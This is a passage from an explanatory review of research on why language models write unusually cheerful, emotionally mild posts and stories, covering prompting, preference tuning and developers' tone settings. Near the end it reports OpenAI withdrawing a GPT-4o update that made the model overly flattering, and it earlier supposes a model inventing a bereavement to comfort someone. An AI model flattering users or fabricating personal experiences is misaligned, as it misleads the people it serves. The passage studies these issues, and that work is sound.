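| Minimising | 56.8% | 19.4% | 26.8% | 33.0% |

For severe concerns, the model's replies were dismissive about twice as often as people's. The difference in minimising, about six percentage points across 379 posts, is less certain because it is just within what chance could produce. For mild concerns, such as a bad date, Reddit users were dismissive much more often than the model, and also minimised much more often, even in the replies that other users had ranked highest.

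The result for severe concerns is also less reliable because the annotators often disagreed about those replies (Cohen's kappa was about 0.31, compared with 0.88 for mild concerns). It is hard to judge whether "he would want you to be happy" comforts a grieving person or dismisses her. The assistants most people use are also far larger than the model in the study, so its rate of dismissive replies is a poor guide to theirs.

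People also comforted others by mentioning a similar experience of their own, especially when answering severe posts. The model hardly ever did this. A model has no dead parent or failed marriage to mention. It could invent one, but a grieving person might feel deceived on finding out.

Annotators also compared the two replies to each post without knowing which came from a person. For mild concerns, they found the model's reply more comforting in 65.8% of cases. For severe concerns, they preferred the person's reply in 50.1%. The article's text and charts disagree about several of the other percentages. Almajed and ALdayel accept that simple encouragement can be enough when little is at stake, but advise against relying on models to comfort people who are grieving or severely anxious.

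Some writers want an upbeat tone themselves. PsyPost's *How college students actually use AI for their writing assignments* reports that students most often asked for help with revision, which included changing the tone. The article doesn't report how many wanted to sound happier, but a person who writes bluntly might well want help with a thank-you letter. A disabled person introducing herself to new colleagues may also prefer to mention her achievements and leave out her medical history. This differs from a model leaving it out without being asked, because she has made the choice herself.

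Bombieri and colleagues acknowledge that one disabled person might appreciate being portrayed as an inspiring model of resilience, while another might find this disrespectful to the pain they have to endure. Their prompts named only a disability, not which of these two people the model should write as.

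## Whether instructions or training can remove the surplus

A disabled person who wants to sound inspiring and one who finds that tone disrespectful could each say so in the prompt. This would work if the tone is only a default that a model uses when the prompt doesn't specify one. It would usually fail if the tone reflects a limit, with some kinds of text so improbable for a tuned model that it seldom produces them even when asked.

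Whether instructions can remove the surplus is evidence about its cause. If the surplus disappeared when the prompt named a private reader, the model had probably been imitating how people write in public. If the model still wrote mild posts when explicitly asked for bleak ones, preference tuning would be a likelier cause, because people have written plenty of bleak posts for models to learn from. But preference tuning could also cause a surplus that disappears on request, because it makes some texts less probable without making them impossible, and one sentence in the prompt could be enough to reverse the effect.

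### Asking for an emotion

Sahler and Jentzsch (2025), in *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, on 40 factual questions and 40 that invited a more personal answer. When the prompt didn't mention emotion, a classifier labelled 38 of the factual answers neutral. It labelled 21 of the personal answers joyful, one angry, one fearful and none sad.

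They then asked for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise in turn, which gave 480 answers for each version of the prompt. The F1 score compares the requested emotions with the ones the classifier detected, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction to answer "expressing disgust", or another emotion | 0.738 |
| Instruction plus the best persona, a man called Paul | 0.739 |
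| Instruction plus a request to explain how the answer expresses the emotion | 0.533 |
| Six examples written by a person | 0.785 |
| Six examples written by a model | 0.605 |
| Fine-tuning on 96 human-written examples | 0.743 |

A plain one-sentence instruction worked nearly as well as anything else. Adding a persona usually lowered the score, even when the persona felt the emotion or was an expert in expressing it. So a user who wants an angry post should probably ask for anger rather than only describe an angry person.

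The human-written examples did best, but their lead of 0.785 over 0.738 could be partly luck, since Sahler and Jentzsch tried many versions and this one scored highest. Six human-written examples by a different writer scored only 0.645, so the results depend heavily on which examples the user picks. When the examples contained hashtags and emojis, the model copied those as well as the emotion. The fine-tuned model expressed the emotions but repeated itself, which Sahler and Jentzsch attribute to the small number of examples.

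Answers can score high without resembling what people write. When asked to give the chemical formula of table salt in a sad tone, the model replied that it felt sad because it didn't know. That reply scores well because it names an emotion. Similarly, the models in Bombieri and colleagues' study named "sadness" where Reddit users described what had happened to them.

Vague instructions can also replace one excess with another. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that two models rarely answered users' anger with anger, or disgust with disgust, which is reasonable for an assistant. The instruction "You are very emotional" changed their tone a great deal, but also made them reply sadly to many messages that weren't sad.

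### Life stories based on real people's questionnaires

A detailed description of a person can change the tone of a model's writing without naming an emotion. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Hrkalovic, 2026) used personality questionnaires from 290 people. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's answers into a description of about 1,000 words, and GPT-4.1 then answered a 24-part life-story interview as that person. Three other models rated each part for ten features, including warmth, vulnerability and emotional valence.

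The stories' tone varied with the profile. People who scored higher on Emotionality, a trait that covers fearfulness, anxiety and sentimentality, got somewhat less positive stories (a correlation of −0.23), and their stories alternated more between positive and negative parts (0.30). These people's own tone also varied more from one real conversation to another, but this correlation was weaker (0.17).

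Wigler and colleagues also compared the stories with recorded conversations by 248 of the participants. Nine of the ten features correlated significantly, at between 0.131 and 0.268. The correlation for emotional valence was 0.218, which accounts for about 5% of the differences between people. Weak correlations are unsurprising, because the stories ran to about 8,000 words and the conversations lasted three minutes. But the descriptions included biographical facts from the participants' conversations, which may have raised the correlations a little.

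Like Contreras's correlations, these can't reveal a bias that all the stories share. Wigler and colleagues had no life stories told by the participants themselves, so they couldn't measure a surplus.

Without a personality profile, three leading models all scored near the top of the five-point scale for honesty-humility and conscientiousness, and near the bottom for emotionality. GPT-4.1's honesty-humility score was 1.78 points too high without a profile. Detailed profiles corrected most of this error, removing 1.41 points, though some of the error may have come from the model that scored the stories.

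This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that personas became more positive as they became more detailed. But the models in that study invented the extra details, whereas these details came from real people's answers. Adding detail probably reduces the surplus only when someone other than the model supplies it.

### Why tuning can't reward what a model never writes

The best evidence for a limit comes from an attempt to remove it by training. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, tuned Llama 3.1 8B to hit a requested valence and arousal (how activated or agitated a text is), each on a scale from −1 to +1. They measured success by the "gain", the slope of the achieved score against the requested one. The gain is 1 if the model follows requests exactly and 0 if it ignores them.

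After tuning, the gain was 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for arousal. Requests for the most positive tone possible, +1, produced an average valence of about 0.19. The tone nearly always changed in the requested direction (requested and achieved valence correlated at 0.94), but by much less than requested.

The training method explains how this can happen. For each request, the model writes several replies, and a scoring program estimates the valence and arousal of each. If one reply is clearly closer to the target than another, the two become a training pair. Training then minimises this quantity over all the pairs:

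```
loss = ln(1 + exp(−m))
m = β × [ ln(new prob. of closer reply / old prob. of closer reply)
        − ln(new prob. of other reply / old prob. of other reply) ]
```

The loss falls as the closer reply gains probability relative to the other. The formula includes only replies the model has written.

In an invented example that ignores arousal, a user wants a furious post with a valence of −0.9, and the model writes four replies that score +0.05, −0.04, −0.10 and −0.22. Kim and Khalid required the two replies in a training pair to differ by more than 0.2 in their distance from the target, so the only usable pair is −0.22 against +0.05. Training on it makes a mildly annoyed reply more probable than a neutral one. A furious reply would have been closer to the target than either, but the model didn't write one, so the loss doesn't directly reward fury. In the experiment, the model hardly went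 beyond its own samples, though it could have learned that lower targets call for darker words. Even the most extreme reply in each set averaged only about 0.22 from neutral on valence and 0.13 on arousal.

Drawing more replies helps when extreme replies are rare but do occur. If 1% of replies are furious, a set of four contains at least one about 4% of the time, and a set of 16 about 15% of the time. Kim and Khalid spread the targets evenly across the range, drew 16 replies per request and raised the temperature to 1.2 to make unusual replies more likely.

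| Model and training | Valence gain | Arousal gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, targets typical of ordinary text | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Llama, evenly spread targets | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Llama, evenly spread targets and more varied replies | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 8B, evenly spread targets and more varied replies | 0.44 | 0.25 |

The improvement in valence supports their explanation, although they changed the temperature and the number of replies together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Arousal hardly improved in Llama, which still wrote almost no agitated replies.

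The gains probably make the models look worse than they are. The scoring program learned from a collection of mostly neutral sentences, and it gave only +0.37 to a reply that began "I'm thrilled to hear", so perhaps no sensible reply could reach +1. Kim and Khalid didn't ask people to write to the same targets, so nobody knows what gain a person would get.

The models fell short of very positive targets as well as very negative ones. This is a limit on intensity, similar to how preference tuning made OLMo's fiction calmer. It could help explain why rage is missing from models' posts, but not why "grateful" and "excited" are so common in them. The experiment also doesn't show which stage of training is responsible, because both models had already been through post-training. Drawing replies from the untuned versions of Llama and Qwen would show whether they started with a wider range.

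Some evidence suggests that strongly negative text is especially hard to get from language models. In *SENSESHIFT*, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) told nine models to replace one sentence of a short story with a sentence at a given VADER score. The correlation between requested and achieved scores was 0.15 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.79 for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model from August 2025. Even gpt-oss-120b's errors were largest for strongly negative targets and shrank steadily as the targets became more positive. This may partly reflect the stories, which were mostly neutral or upbeat. Masoudian and colleagues noticed, while editing with their own system, that a sentence is harder to make negative when the text around it is cheerful. The larger models generally did much better than the smaller ones, so today's leading models, which the study didn't include, may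 follow such requests more closely.

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity while it writes. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) reports that adjusting the components involved in an emotion controlled the tone better than prompting did. The study covered six basic emotions, which don't include gratitude or pride. Masoudian and colleagues tried a simpler internal adjustment on three small models, and it barely worked.

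### A hard week, requested in different ways

Suppose a user asks a model to "write a social media post about a hard week". An invented but typical result might be:

> This week tested me. The boiler broke, my son was ill and I missed three shifts. But I'm so grateful for the friends who checked in, and proud of us for getting through it. Hard weeks don't last. Excited for a fresh start on Monday!

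The user could instead specify the audience, the facts and the ending:

> Write a message of about 50 words to three old friends in a private group chat. The boiler has been broken since Tuesday and the landlord hasn't rung back. My son had a temperature, so I missed three shifts and lost £240. I shouted at him on Thursday and haven't said sorry. Rent is due on the first and I can't cover it. Leave all of this unresolved. Don't add events, feelings or lessons.

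A model that followed these instructions might write:

> Boiler's been off since Tuesday and the landlord still hasn't rung back. Sam had a temperature so I missed three shifts, that's £240. Shouted at him on Thursday as well and I haven't said sorry. Rent's due on the first and I haven't got it. Anyway, that's my week.

A lazier remedy is to keep the original request and ban "grateful", "proud" and "excited":

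> This week tested me. The boiler broke, my son was ill and I missed three shifts. But I have the best friends anyone could ask for, and we came out of it stronger. Hard weeks don't last. Monday is a clean slate!

| What to count | Original request | Three words banned | Audience, facts and ending specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Grateful", "proud" and "excited" | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Turns from trouble to comfort | 1 | 1 | 0 |
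| Lessons or hopeful endings | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Problems still open at the end | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Counting words alone would make the ban look successful, but the story still goes from trouble to friends to a fresh start. Anyone testing a prompt should therefore also have readers mark the turn and the ending, without telling them which prompt produced which post. The tester should also check for invented facts, such as the son's name in the private message.

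Changing one detail of a prompt can likewise leave the plot much the same. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) examined 50 stories by GPT-4o-mini for each of 236 countries and found that the plots were much alike. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes work in which ChatGPT and Gemini told noncitizens' lives as a hero's journey, with positive feelings and economic success but little trauma.

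Instructions can also overcorrect. *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (2025) used two prompts to counter models' steadily cheerful stories. The first was for stories covering the full range of real experience, good and bad. The second was for stories about difficulties and disappointments, and it discouraged happy resolutions. The negative prompt can show what a model is able to write, but it would imitate people poorly, since they do sometimes thank their friends after a hard week. The right target is the rate at which people use words of gratitude, pride and excitement when given the same request, which is seldom zero.

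The long request changes the audience, the facts and the ending at once, so if it worked, researchers wouldn't know which change mattered. They could test all eight combinations of these changes, generating perhaps 60 posts from each in separate conversations. If only the instruction about the ending removed the surplus, the surplus would come from the shape of the story rather than the audience or the choice of events.

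This remedy suits someone writing about her own week, because she knows what happened. But a city council using a model to simulate its residents would have to put problems such as debts and broken boilers into the prompts itself, so it would learn only what it had already written.

### What developers have chosen

Developers often change their models' tone through training and instructions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it "overly flattering or agreeable". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, and that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train its models. OpenAI's account of how immediate approval can distort a model's tone fits the preference-tuning view well.

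After users complained that GPT-5 was too cold, OpenAI made it say things like "good question" more often and reported that internal tests showed no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. OpenAI described GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.1 Instant, as "warmer by default". In December 2025, the company let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

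OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two more changes to GPT-5.2 Instant in early 2026. In January, OpenAI made its personality more conversational by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's message. In February, it made the tone "more measured and grounded". At least some of ChatGPT's warmth is therefore a default that a few lines of instruction can change. Because such defaults can change, researchers who collect posts through ChatGPT need to record the date and settings as well as the model's name.

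OpenAI's published guidance has become less specific about tone. In early 2025, OpenAI described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" in its Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. In the same version, OpenAI said it wanted models to be a "firm sounding board" and not a "sponge that doles out praise", as The Decoder reported. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 29, 2026, organises the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, and drops much of the detailed advice on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

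Nearly all of this concerns how ChatGPT addresses its users. Flattery praises the user, for example by calling her weak draft brilliant, whereas the cheerfulness in a story belongs to a character. A model could criticise her draft frankly and still end its own version with a narrator who is grateful for everything. Reducing flattery might make such narrators less cheerful if both habits come from rewarding pleasant words in general, but not if the model has learned that social media posts end happily. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could look into this by setting warmth and enthusiasm to their lowest levels and asking again for a post about a hard week.
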